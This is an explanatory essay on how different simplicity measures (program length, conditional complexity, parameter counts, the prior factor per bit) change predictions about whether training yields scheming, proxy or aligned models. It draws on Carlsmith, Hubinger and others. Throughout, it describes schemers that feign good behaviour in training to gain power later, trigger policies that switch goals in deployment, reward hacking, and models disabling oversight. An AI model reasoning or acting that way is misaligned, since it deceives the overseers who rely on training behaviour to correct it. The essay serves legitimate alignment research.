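# How the choice of complexity measure changes simplicity arguments about the goals neural networks learn

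## Why training data do not settle which goal a network learns

Simplicity arguments are attempts to predict a trained neural network's goal by asking which of its possible goals is simplest. AI safety researchers make these arguments because a network's behaviour in training often fits several goals equally well. Some conclude that training favours deceptive models and others that it works against them, partly because they mean different things by "simple". A goal can be short to write down but slow to act on. Similarly, a policy, the rule by which a model turns inputs into actions, can be a short program that takes many elementary operations to run.

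A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts from random weights. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, nudges all the weights in those directions, and repeats with new examples. This is gradient descent; the usual variant, which uses a random batch of examples at each step, is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In reinforcement learning, the program uses a reward instead and changes the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the network. In *Scheming AIs*, a book-length study of whether advanced models will feign good motives, Carlsmith (2023) points out that reinforcement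 learning leaves open what objective, if any, forms inside the model.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training data, and every label is right. A policy that reports whether the code is correct scores perfectly, and so does one that predicts what the engineer would say. The two policies give different answers only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The training set contains no such code, because the engineer could not have labelled it reliably.

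They define this predicament in terms of S, the set of conditions available for training (formally, a set of probability distributions over the environment), and U, the training objective, a function that scores what happens. The training environment is *ambiguous* between U and another objective Ũ if, under every distribution in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for U and Ũ. The objective Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, under some distribution, every policy that maximises Ũ scores very badly on U. When both conditions hold, that distribution must lie outside S. An agent *misgeneralises* its goal if it is fully competent at U throughout S, but on new distributions is fully competent at Ũ and does very badly at U.

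From these definitions, Friedl and colleagues prove a lemma about training strategies that may output any agent that is optimal on S. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such a strategy may output an agent that misgeneralises, because an agent that pursues Ũ everywhere is also optimal for U on S. The lemma gives no probability for this outcome. Its premise treats all agents with equally good scores alike, whereas real training processes are more likely to produce some of them than others.

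Agents sometimes learn the wrong one of two such goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes agents trained in small simulated mazes. They did well on levels where the intended goal and a proxy required the same moves. On levels where the two required different moves, some agents competently pursued the proxy, although it was not part of their training reward.

Developers can break a particular tie between goals by adding training cases that distinguish them. If they want a model to collect gold coins but it might have learned to pursue anything gold, they can scatter other gold objects through the training levels and reward only coins. Deliberately searching for such cases is a form of adversarial training. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk to which Carlsmith's study often responds, Hubinger (2022) supposes for the sake of argument that developers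 have carried this to its limit, so that every surviving model fully understands what they want. Even then, the survivors can include a model that has a quite different goal and behaves as its developers wish in order to get through training. More cases of the same sort do not expose it, because it can work out what each case calls for and do that.

### Inductive bias

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes training more likely to produce one model than another that fits the data equally well. The network's architecture, the distribution of starting weights, the details of the optimiser and any penalty on large weights all contribute to it. The bias can be quite consistent, as when networks that could sort pictures by colour or by shape learn to use colour.

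Bayes' theorem gives a clean picture of what such a bias does. Let D be the training data and let m₁ and m₂ be two models. Then

P(m₁ | D) / P(m₂ | D) = [P(D | m₁) / P(D | m₂)] × [P(m₁) / P(m₂)].

If both models predict the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and more data of the same kind will leave it at 1. The comparison then depends only on the ratio of prior probabilities. A simplicity argument sets that ratio, usually by giving more complex models lower prior probabilities, so its conclusion depends on how one measures complexity.

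The tie need not be exact for this to matter. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple, misaligned solution u with a complex, aligned solution v that has the lower loss. By an approximation from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks, the log-odds in favour of the simple solution after n training examples are roughly

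n × (ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) × log n,

where ℓ is the average loss and λ is a measure of complexity that is lower for solutions in broad, flat regions of weight space. The first term counts against the simple solution and grows in proportion to n. The second counts in its favour and grows only with the logarithm of n. With a loss difference of 0.001 and a complexity difference of 10, figures made up for illustration, the simple solution stays ahead until n reaches about 117,000. So data that slightly favour the intended goal can still leave a simpler rival in front for a long time. The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner and becomes accurate only as n grows large; Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat its application to SGD as a hypothesis.

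Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, divide the problem in much the same way. One factor is a motivation's fitness, meaning how far it leads to behaviour that causes training to keep it. The other is an "implicit prior", which loosely covers everything else, including simplicity, speed, the number of goals of each type, and habits left over from imitating human text. They also explain why the tie may not hold when the reward is faulty. For example, if some of the tests that a coding model has to pass are wrong, a model that does what its developers intend gets less reward than one that also satisfies the wrong tests. Training then disfavours the intended goal even before simplicity is considered.

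### The kinds of model

The *intended goal* is the goal that the developers want the network to have. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that calls for the same behaviour on the training data. Carlsmith uses the example of a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins. If coins are the only gold things in the training environment, a model that wants gold things in general earns as much reward as one that wants only gold coins. In an environment where gold cupcakes are easier to reach than gold coins, the model with the proxy goal goes for the cupcakes.

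A *reward-seeker* wants the reward itself, and collects coins because coins bring reward. Carlsmith restricts the term to reward within the current episode, where an episode is roughly the stretch of time beyond which a model can ignore the consequences of its actions without being penalised in training. Mallen and Shlegeris widen the class to *fitness-seekers*, which pursue their own selection or something that closely causes it. A reward-seeker and a model that wants to be selected would act differently if developers credibly offered a high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker would accept, even though it could foresee that the developers would then try to train the tendency away, while the other model would keep behaving well. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple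 and a model can act on it without reasoning about how reward serves some further goal. Redwood's later essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* judges that the misalignment of current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

A *schemer* behaves well in training because this serves a long-term goal of its own. Hubinger and others call such a model *deceptively aligned*. According to Carlsmith, a schemer must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, care about what happens after the episode ends, and conclude that scoring well now will bring power later, to itself or to other AI systems. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that is coherently goal-directed, aware of its situation, somewhat more capable than humans, and trained with the standard methods of 2023.

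People often confuse goal misgeneralisation with scheming. The model that goes for the gold cupcakes has learned the wrong goal, but it has no plan about its own training, and it loses reward the first time a cupcake turns up. A schemer in the same position would know that the developers want coins and would fetch coins for as long as it thought they could still correct it. Carlsmith makes the same distinction using a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans ended up wanting other things, such as pleasure and status. That may count as goal misgeneralisation, but it would be scheming only if people were having as many children as possible in order to gain power for their values later, and few people do that.

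*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the behavioural selection model, observes that the same behaviour in training can be followed by radically different outcomes in deployment. A model whose goal is to score well on the current task may keep doing roughly that, while one whose goal is long-run power may try to disable oversight once it can.

### Path dependence

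Any ranking of finished models assumes something about how training produces them. *Path dependence* is the degree to which the final model depends on the path training took. When it is low, runs that start differently produce similar models, and it makes sense to ask which of the available solutions is simplest. A chance event early in training can determine the final model when path dependence is high.

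*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hubinger and Hebbar, 2022) divides path dependence into eight properties, including how much repeated runs differ, whether circuits that form early survive to the end, and whether the finished model can be predicted from the half-trained one. Simplicity arguments depend most on the property the paper calls a closed-form inductive bias, which is a rule for inspecting two finished designs and telling which is more likely to result from training. One such rule would be to count the components of each design and pick the one with fewer. Without such a rule, a forecaster has to work out which circuits form in the first tenth of training, then which form next given those, and so on to the end.

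Hubinger and Hebbar treat the eight properties as one cluster because they suspect the properties are correlated, though they say they have not proved it. Carlsmith objects to this grouping because whether a different random start changes the result is a separate question from whether the result depends on having to build a model piece by piece. For example, evolution seems to have great difficulty producing wheels, perhaps because the intermediate steps are not useful by themselves. If evolution ran a hundred times and never produced a wheel, the result would be consistent across runs but would still depend on the path.

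Most of the evidence concerns differences between training runs. Hubinger cites repeated fine-tunings of BERT, an early language model, on identical data, in which some runs generalised alike and others very differently. In reinforcement learning, the same set-up can succeed or fail depending on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarises work on the initial training of language models that found broadly stable dynamics across seeds, with some outlying runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports more variation. In its experiments with eight seeds and models of 1.3 billion parameters, benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the order of the data was the same and only the starting weights differed. One common benchmark and the error in predicting Wikipedia text held fairly steady. Variation in accuracy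 is weak evidence about goals, since two models can answer different numbers of questions correctly without having different goals.

Hubinger cites *grokking* as evidence for the opposite view, that the path training takes has little effect on the result. A network learning an arithmetic task can behave more or less at random for a very long time and then converge on the exact algorithm, so the early period seems to leave no trace. Chris Mingard and collaborators compared the probability that SGD finds a given solution with the probability of getting that solution by repeatedly drawing random starting weights and keeping only the draws that fit the data. The two were fairly close. If that holds widely, the inductive bias comes mostly from how random weights translate into functions, and the training path adds little. Carlsmith gives the Mingard result some weight but finds the rest of the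 evidence weaker than it looks. The variation among the BERT runs is compatible with Mingard's account, since random draws vary too, and grokking is compatible with a final algorithm that depends partly on the order in which its parts were learned.

In 2022 Hubinger thought low path dependence slightly more likely than high. A year later Carlsmith guessed that the path matters, and Hubinger and Hebbar expect path dependence to vary with the task and the architecture. The usual simplicity arguments require it to be low. If it is high, a model could acquire a long-term goal early and keep it even though the training process would favour another model in a direct comparison. A ranking by complexity would then give the wrong prediction.

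### Measures of simplicity and four toy policies

Several kinds of complexity measure could serve as the prior. Length measures count the bits in the shortest program that implements a policy. Time measures count the computation the policy needs when it runs. Weight-based measures use either how small a network's parameters can be while still implementing a function, or the share of all possible weight settings that implement it. Sensitivity measures how many small changes to an input change the output. Output complexity depends only on the list of answers a model gives on a chosen set of inputs.

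We can compare the complexity measures using four toy policies with fixed lengths and running times. All four produce the same output on every training input. They also share a world model (stored knowledge of how things work) and a planner (the machinery that finds actions to serve a goal), as Hubinger assumes aligned and deceptive models do. The lengths below count only what each policy adds to these shared parts. Running time is per episode, in units of the direct policy's time.

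| Policy | What it acts on | Added length | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The intended goal | 40 bits | 1 |
| Proxy | A goal that matches the intended goal on the training data | 25 bits | 1 |
| Scheming | A simple long-term goal, from which it works out in each episode that it should behave well | 20 bits | 4 |
| Trigger | The intended goal, unless a rare sign of deployment appears; then the simple long-term goal | 40 + 20 + 30 = 90 bits | 1.01 |

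The numbers are invented, but their order has a rationale. The proxy goal is shorter than the intended one because it leaves out a condition that the training data never test, as "gold things" leaves out "coins", though a real proxy could just as well be longer. The scheming policy needs extra reasoning in every episode, but it has the shortest goal because training barely constrains what the goal is, as long as it is long-term. People who expect schemers to be simple make this assumption about goals, and others dispute it.

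The trigger policy contains both goals and a 30-bit test for when to switch between them. Checking each input takes a hundredth of the direct policy's time. The trigger policy is not a schemer by the definition above, because during training it acts on the intended goal with no ulterior purpose, but it may do the same harm as a schemer once the sign appears. Some real models also change their aims with the context. Mallen and Shlegeris mention one, studied at the AI company Anthropic, that exploited flaws in its scoring when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation. The table does not include a reward-seeker, which would resemble the proxy policy in having a goal within the episode and the scheming policy in having to work out what earns reward.

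## Description length and the argument that schemers are simple

The best-known simplicity argument for expecting schemers measures simplicity by program length. Andrey Kolmogorov proposed this measure in 1965, and Ray Solomonoff had used much the same idea slightly earlier in a theory of prediction. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the sequence itself is likely to print it. The complexity of a policy is the length of the shortest program that turns each input into the action the policy specifies.

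The definition ignores running time, so a program that prints the first billion digits of pi counts as short even if it takes years to finish. No program can compute K for every string, because a search for the shortest program has to try candidates that may never halt, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Finding a program that prints a string gives an upper limit on K, but a shorter one may exist undiscovered. The bit counts in arguments about goals are therefore guesses or stipulations.

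To turn lengths into probabilities, one gives a program of length L the weight 2^−L, which is the chance that a run of fair coin flips spells out that program. If no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1 and can serve as a prior. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Since many programs may print the same string, the total weight of a string x is

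m(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that print x,

where |p| is the length of p. By a result called the coding theorem, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out, m(x) is always within a constant factor of 2^−K(x). The shortest program thus carries at least a fixed fraction of the total, however many longer ones do the same job.

### Comparing the shortest goals

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger applies this measure to models that even adversarial training can no longer tell apart. He pictures each model as a world model, an optimiser that searches for good actions, and a goal for the optimiser to pursue. Roughly, then,

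K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(optimiser) + K(goal).

All the surviving models need about the same world knowledge and planning ability, so the first two terms cancel. Hubinger then looks for the shortest goal that each class of model could have.

An *internally aligned* model has the intended goal written into it. Its program has to spell out what the developers want, in full.

A *corrigibly aligned* model has an instruction to find out what the developers want and do that. Hubinger compares it to a duckling, which hatches with no description of its mother and follows the first thing it sees. That rule is short, but the duckling will follow a human if it sees one first, and a rule that always picks out the mother is longer. Similarly, a model might learn to follow whatever a certain human says, or whoever sits in a certain chair, or the head of the company. Training would penalise each of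 these rules whenever it gave the wrong result, so the model's description has to be long enough to include the shortest pointer that works in every training case.

A *deceptively aligned* model can have any goal that extends far enough into the future to make good behaviour in training worthwhile. Goals about paperclips, stamps or gold coins would all qualify. The model's description therefore only has to be long enough to specify the shortest such goal.

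As developers ask for something more complicated, the goals of the two aligned classes take longer to describe, while the shortest long-term goal stays the same length. Hubinger concludes that training should favor deceptive models if the training objective is complex enough.

Someone in Hubinger's audience objected that a schemer must be the more complex model, because it has to represent both its own goal and the training process. Hubinger replied that the schemer needs more computation but not a longer program. While running, it works out what the developers want, and the result exists only in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it processes an input, so the weights don't have to store it. Similarly, a short program can output the digits of pi without containing them in its text. Hubinger concedes that the extra reasoning makes schemers slower.

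He also lets the simplest member of each class stand for the whole class, arguing that simplicity priors allow this. The coding theorem only partly supports this step, because it covers programs with the same output, whereas schemers with different long-term goals will behave differently outside training. If a thousand such goals had equally short descriptions, the class of schemers would have a thousand times the weight of any one schemer.

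### Scores for the toy policies

The lengths of the four toy policies already leave out the world model and the planner, so they can go straight into the prior.

| Policy | Added length | Weight relative to the scheming policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 20 bits | 1 |
| Proxy | 25 bits | 1/32 |
| Direct | 40 bits | about 1 in a million |
| Trigger | 90 bits | about 1 in 10²¹ |

The scheming policy's description is 20 bits shorter than the direct policy's, which gives it odds of 2²⁰ to one over the direct policy, and the training data do not change these odds. If the policies compared here were the only candidates, the scheming policy would have a probability of about 97 per cent and the proxy policy would have nearly all the rest. The trigger policy is the least probable because its description must include both goals and the switch.

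Most of the direct policy's disadvantage is unrelated to scheming. The proxy policy makes no plans about its own training, yet it is already 15 bits ahead of the direct policy. Hubinger excludes such proxies by assuming that adversarial training has eliminated them all, which leaves only the direct and scheming policies to compare. If the developers' intended goal took 60 bits to describe, the scheming policy's lead over the direct policy would grow to 40 bits, or odds of about a trillion to one.

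Hubinger called the size of the real gap the number of bits that developers are "underwater". He suggested that a modest measure such as combining several models might close a 10-bit gap, but that developers might have to rebuild their training methods from scratch to close a gap of 10,000 bits. He thought the true figure was unclear.

The toy figures also assign no bits to the schemer's extra reasoning, and Carlsmith questions this. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating, and the machinery for that could need extra parameters. Twenty bits of such machinery would cancel the scheming policy's advantage. A reader commenting on Hubinger's talk argues that, to behave well, a schemer needs a full specification of the training objective in its world model and a way for its planner to refer to it. An aligned model could use the same reference as its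 goal, in which case the two models might differ by very few bits. The reader also doubts that a long-term goal adds little complexity, since the world model and the planner must first be able to handle the long term. All three objections challenge the step that cancels everything except the goal. Hubinger does not necessarily expect real models to divide neatly into three parts, and offers the picture as something concrete enough to analyse.

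### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language. Suppose K_A measures lengths in language A and K_B in language B. A program written in B will run in A if one puts an interpreter for B in front of it, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same trick works in the other direction. Together they give the *invariance theorem*:

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

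where c depends on the two languages but is the same for every x.

People often ignore c because it is only a constant, which is harmless for long objects but not for small differences in complexity. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would differ by "hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands of bits". A difference of that size leaves the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes, but it is far larger than the 20 bits that separate the scheming policy from the direct one. Even in the binary lambda calculus, an extremely compact language, an interpreter for the language itself takes 232 bits.

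A change of language can also make one program c bits longer and the other c bits shorter, so the odds between two hypotheses can change by a factor of up to 4^c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same limit for how far a change of machine can raise the prior weight of a single hypothesis. With c = 10, the factor is 4¹⁰ (about a million), exactly the scheming policy's lead. A reversal could happen, for example, in a language where the intended goal is a built-in command 5 bits long. If the other lengths stayed the same, the direct policy would be 15 bits ahead of the scheming policy.

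The choice of machine can also change the order of the other policies. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) compares a string of zeros with a string that begins with zeros and then changes to ones. The unchanging string is simpler on a "natural" machine, but the changing string is simpler on what the paper calls a "gruesome" machine, after "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. The trigger policy resembles the changing string, since it acts on one goal until a sign appears and on another goal afterwards. On a gruesome machine, it could have a shorter description than the direct policy. Defenders of Solomonoff's approach reply that the choice of machine matters less as data come in, because all such priors converge on the same predictions. This reply doesn't help here, because more training data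 of the same kind cannot separate the toy policies.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that something similar can happen to AIXI, an idealised agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. They choose an arbitrary policy and construct a prior that gives heavy weight to one environment. That environment is normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but any departure brings zero reward for ever. AIXI then follows the policy unless it already expects very little reward from doing so. While it does, it observes exactly what it would in a normal world, so its belief in the punishment never weakens. The prior is contrived, but it is still a universal prior, and Leike and Hutter see no answer in sight to the question of which machine is the natural one.

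*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the exact choice of reference machine matters little if everyone agrees on a minimal one that has short interpreters for the other languages people want to use. This convention is sensible for proving theorems but less useful for making predictions about training. In training, the relevant language is determined by what a network's architecture and optimiser make easy to encode, which researchers cannot settle by agreement.

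Hubinger's claim about growing complexity depends less on the choice of language than any fixed score does, because the constant c does not grow with the goal. If the intended goal became longer without limit while the shortest long-term goal stayed the same length, the schemer's goal would eventually have the shorter description in every language. Likewise, a constant in the hundreds could not reverse a gap of 10,000 bits, but it might reverse a gap of 10 or 20.

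### What "simple" means for a network

Carlsmith is unsure when the constant matters to arguments about scheming. He suspects that many discussions implicitly assume "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is objective and that the various measures all capture it imperfectly. He grants that different measures often agree, but he does not want to rely on this, so he separates several meanings of "simplicity".

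*Re-writing simplicity* is the length of the program that results from rewriting a network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This is Hubinger's official notion, and it assumes that the algorithm has a compact description that isn't just a copy of the network. *Parameter simplicity* is, roughly, how few of the network's parameters the algorithm uses. This notion is vaguer, but it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and it concerns a resource that is limited in training. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work, which plausibly raises reward. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to think that SGD favours simplicity. This argument supports a preference for re-writing simplicity only to the extent that algorithms with short programs also use few parameters, and he thinks Hubinger sometimes conflates the two notions.

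He warns most strongly against *trivial simplicity*, which is another name for a high prior probability. Suppose each of a thousand people in a town is equally likely to be a murderer. "The murderer is a man" then needs less evidence than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and someone might call it simpler for that reason. In this sense, simpler hypotheses are more likely by definition. If a person thinks schemers are likely because there are so many possible ones, calling them "simple" in this sense adds no second argument. Hubinger's comparison of goals depends on the claim that some particular schemer has a shorter algorithm than any aligned model.

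Some of the appeal of the 2^−L prior is trivial for a related reason. Any probability distribution over infinitely many programs must give very little weight to nearly all the long ones, because the total cannot exceed 1. A general preference for short programs is therefore a weak assumption. Hubinger's conclusion depends on two stronger ones, the choice of programming language and the rule that each additional bit halves a program's weight.

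### Should goals be simple at all?

Hubinger expects successful training methods to favour simplicity because real-world data follow simple patterns, so networks with this bias generalise better. Carlsmith points out that this explanation fits beliefs better than goals. A simple theory of planetary motion has a good chance of being true, but unless some form of moral realism is correct, there are no "true goals" for a simple goal to match. For this bias to extend to goals, SGD would have to resemble a person who thinks there are no moral facts but still prefers a simple morality, out of a habit formed on questions that do have answers.

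Gradient descent could favor simple goals. Nobody has shown that it treats the part of a network that stores facts differently from the part that sets its goals, and a goal that takes up fewer parameters would free some for other uses, whether or not goals can be true. But the saving may be too small to matter, and the success of simple theories in science is poor evidence of its size.

Another difficulty is which goals the argument predicts schemers would have. If SGD selects very strongly for simple goals, schemers win because their goals can be simpler, and the path training takes makes no difference, then the winner should be a schemer with the simplest long-term goal of all. If that goal were "maximize hydrogen", to use Carlsmith's example, the argument would predict a hydrogen-maximiser even if training was all about gold coins and hydrogen never mattered in it. Carlsmith is sceptical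 of such predictions. People who worry about schemers usually describe a model whose goal is more closely connected to its training, such as one that learned to collect gold coins and now wants gold things for all time.

One could answer that whatever matters in training becomes simpler for the model. Humans, for example, find "threat" a simpler idea than "hydrogen", presumably because threats mattered more to their ancestors. But few things matter more in training than the intended goal and the reward, so they should become simpler too. A schemer could still be simpler than its alternatives if some long-term goal was both important in training and very short to describe, but its advantage would probably be smaller than the original argument suggested.

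Strong selection for simple goals also weakens a schemer's motive. Scheming is worthwhile only if the model's goal survives training, and Hubinger expects it to survive because a deceptive model's goal no longer affects its performance. But if SGD keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a model whose goal is not yet the simplest will lose that goal however well it behaves. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's reply that the model should still behave well because, for all it knows, it is the one the inductive bias favours. Carlsmith does not see why a model would believe this if it could tell that its goal was not the simplest.

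Description length leads to even stranger predictions when running time is unlimited. The shortest program that produces a given output might simulate a very simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve, realise that someone is using their universe to compute something, and supply the right output as part of a plan to gain influence outside it. Some people cite this as further support for the idea that simplicity favours schemers. Carlsmith gives such arguments little if any weight, and ordinary training is not a search over all programs with no limit on how long they run.

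### When the intended goal is simple

Hubinger's argument requires the intended goal to be complicated, and he thinks it is not complicated in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which language models learn to predict the next piece of a text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, measure the complexity of a goal by what it adds to a good world model. Nearly everything that makes text hard to predict belongs to the world model, so the instruction to minimise prediction error is very short. They consider its complexity "competitive with the simplest possible long-term goals", unlike that of a goal such as satisfying human preferences. In the toy example, shortening the direct policy's goal from 40 bits to 20 would give the direct and scheming policies the same description length.

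Hubinger and colleagues add that a predictor also needs a specification of what it is predicting. They call this its "camera", meaning the process that turns the state of the world into data, such as the appearance of text on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. Many rules for the camera fit the same training data, and the model has to contain enough information to settle on one. The shortest approach may be to consider every possible source of the data, but the model might then give weight to the possibility that its data come from a simulation, and ruling that out takes extra bits. A schemer could regain its advantage here because it need not store any rule for the camera. It can work out at run time which predictions would bring it the most power. However, a schemer whose goal is paperclips needs its own camera to tell how many paperclips any possible world contains. The outcome depends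 on which camera is simpler, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting training data in as straightforward a way as possible.

The exception may not hold after pre-training. Developers commonly then train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. A predictor could adapt by always predicting what a certain kind of helpful agent would write. When a user describes that agent in a prompt, the weights don't have to contain the description. After reinforcement learning they do, and Hubinger and colleagues think the description could be longer than that of a simple long-term goal plus a habit of working out what earns reward. They expect this problem mainly if path dependence is low. If it is high, a model that starts as a predictor may well remain one.

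Carlsmith is puzzled by the idea that prediction error is much simpler than reward within an episode. If reward is just as simple, a reward-seeker's goal could be as short as a schemer's in any kind of reinforcement learning, and simplicity would give little reason to expect schemers in particular. Hubinger's talk contains a partial answer. "The reward" could mean the value of a mathematical function or the state of certain transistors, among other things, and any of these may be awkward to specify in a model that mainly represents people and objects. But prediction error may raise the same difficulty, since it is also a number computed during training.

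## The complexity of a goal apart from capabilities

The length of a goal depends on what the model already knows. A program that had to define "follow instructions honestly" from scratch would be enormous, because it would first have to define people, language and honesty. A model that already has these concepts needs only enough extra information to make them its goal. *Conditional* Kolmogorov complexity measures that extra information. If w is the world model and g is the goal, K(g | w) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs g when it receives w as input. The length of the two together is then

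K(w, g) ≈ K(w) + K(g | w),

with an error that grows only with the logarithm of the lengths. K(g | w) cannot exceed K(g) by more than a constant, and it is much smaller if the world model contains the concepts that the goal uses.

Hubinger and colleagues used this measure to compare the prediction goal with simple long-term goals. The lengths of the four toy policies are conditional in the same sense.

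Researchers call the extra information a *pointer*. In the simplest picture, the model's goal is "pursue that", and the pointer determines which of the model's concepts "that" refers to. A schemer that wants paperclips might also have a pointer to the paperclip concept in its world model, instead of a full definition of paperclips, as its goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that simplicity favours schemers over models with a pointer to the intended goal only if that pointer takes many more bits than a very simple long-term goal.

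Carlsmith doubts that a more complex concept needs a longer pointer. Wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic ideal that values imperfection and impermanence, is presumably harder to represent than pleasure. But once a model understands both, pursuing one may take no more parameters than pursuing the other. The pointers would differ in length if the model kept its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first. In Carlsmith's example, pleasure is number 15 and takes 23 parameters to represent, while wabi-sabi is number 125,355 and takes 10,000. In binary, 15 has 4 digits and 125,355 has 17, so the pointers differ by only 13 bits even though the concepts differ by nearly 10,000 parameters.

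If networks stored concepts in a numbered list, and the intended goal were number 12,634 while some goal that motivates scheming were among the first 100, the schemer's pointer to its goal would be at least 7 bits shorter. Carlsmith does not claim that networks store concepts this way, and thinks the argument for schemers works better without the list. Some concepts may take fewer parameters than others to turn into goals. Hubinger's comparison then applies to the number of parameters, since a schemer can have whichever long-term goal needs the fewest.

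### Two estimates of the saving

Carlsmith makes two rough estimates of how much a schemer could save. The first is based on how many parameters a concept such as honesty takes up in a trillion-parameter model. He assumes that at most 1 per cent of the parameters, or 10 billion, represent concepts of this complexity, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, which allows at most a million parameters for each. He considers this figure conservative, since dividing by the roughly 500,000 words in an unabridged dictionary would give 20,000. If a schemer's goal took a single parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model.

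Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty anyway to work out what its developers reward, so the second estimate counts only the pointer. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵) that could become goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so an efficient encoding needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the intended goal has a pointer of about average length and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of the model's capacity.

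The limit of 50 bits assumes that the intended goal is a single concept with an average pointer. A goal that combined four such concepts could need 200 bits, plus more to specify how they fit together. But efficient encodings give short labels to things that come up often, and the intended goal comes up constantly in training. Carlsmith expects the details of such an argument to be tricky and does not try to work them out.

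### What an extra bit is worth

Under a prior of 2^−K, 50 extra bits divide a policy's probability by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, even though they are a negligible share of a trillion parameters. The size of the schemer's advantage therefore depends on r, the factor by which each extra bit divides a policy's odds. The prior 2^−K sets r at 2, but r might be much lower in real training. The table gives the odds in favour of the scheming policy over each of the others, including a rival whose goal is 50 bits longer.

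| Rival policy | Extra bits | Odds if r = 2 | Odds if r = 1.1 | Odds if r = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 5 | 32 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
| Direct | 20 | about a million to 1 | 6.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Carlsmith's upper limit | 50 | about 10¹⁵ to 1 | 117 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Trigger | 70 | about 10²¹ to 1 | 790 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The policies come in the same order for any r above 1. But when r is 1.01, the scheming policy is barely ahead of the direct one, and a slight difference in reward could reverse the result.

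Carlsmith's preferred explanation is that training favours simplicity because a shorter algorithm frees parameters for other work. If that is the only reason, r must be very close to 1, because 50 spare parameters in a trillion could hardly improve a model's performance. The factor r could be much larger if the bias comes from the random starting weights. Suppose a longer pointer works only if 50 more weights fall within certain ranges, and a random weight does so half the time. Then the share of sets of starting weights that implement the longer pointer is 2⁵⁰ times smaller than the share that implement the shorter one.

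Carlsmith reads Hubinger as assuming in his talk that SGD selects models with probability proportional to their simplicity, but does not take this for granted himself. He concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be quite small once a model has a good world model.

### Whether networks have a separate goal

Both estimates treat the goal as a separate part of the network. Carlsmith describes this as a "goal-achieving engine" with a "goal slot". If someone changed the contents of the slot, the engine would pursue the new goal just as skilfully. He suspects that real models may be messier.

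Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject "goal realism", their term for the view that a system has a true underlying goal that explains its behaviour. Their own view, "goal reductionism", is that a network learns many rules of thumb, each active in certain contexts. On this view, people may describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal if that description is compact.

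Belrose and Pope argue that a goal slot is inefficient, because a planner that can serve any goal has to keep information irrelevant to its current one and cannot use shortcuts that work only for that goal. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that specialising in one or a few tasks takes relatively few resources. They add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules.

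Belrose and Pope also argue that an objective inside a system may be a poor description of what the system does. Their example is a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate N possible plans for an operation, uses a classifier to score how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. What this system does depends on the plans the language model tends to write as well as on the scores. If N is very large, they expect the chosen plan to exploit the classifier's errors, for example by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They do not expect it to involve blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because there is no reason a classifier trained on past cases would give such a plan an extreme score.

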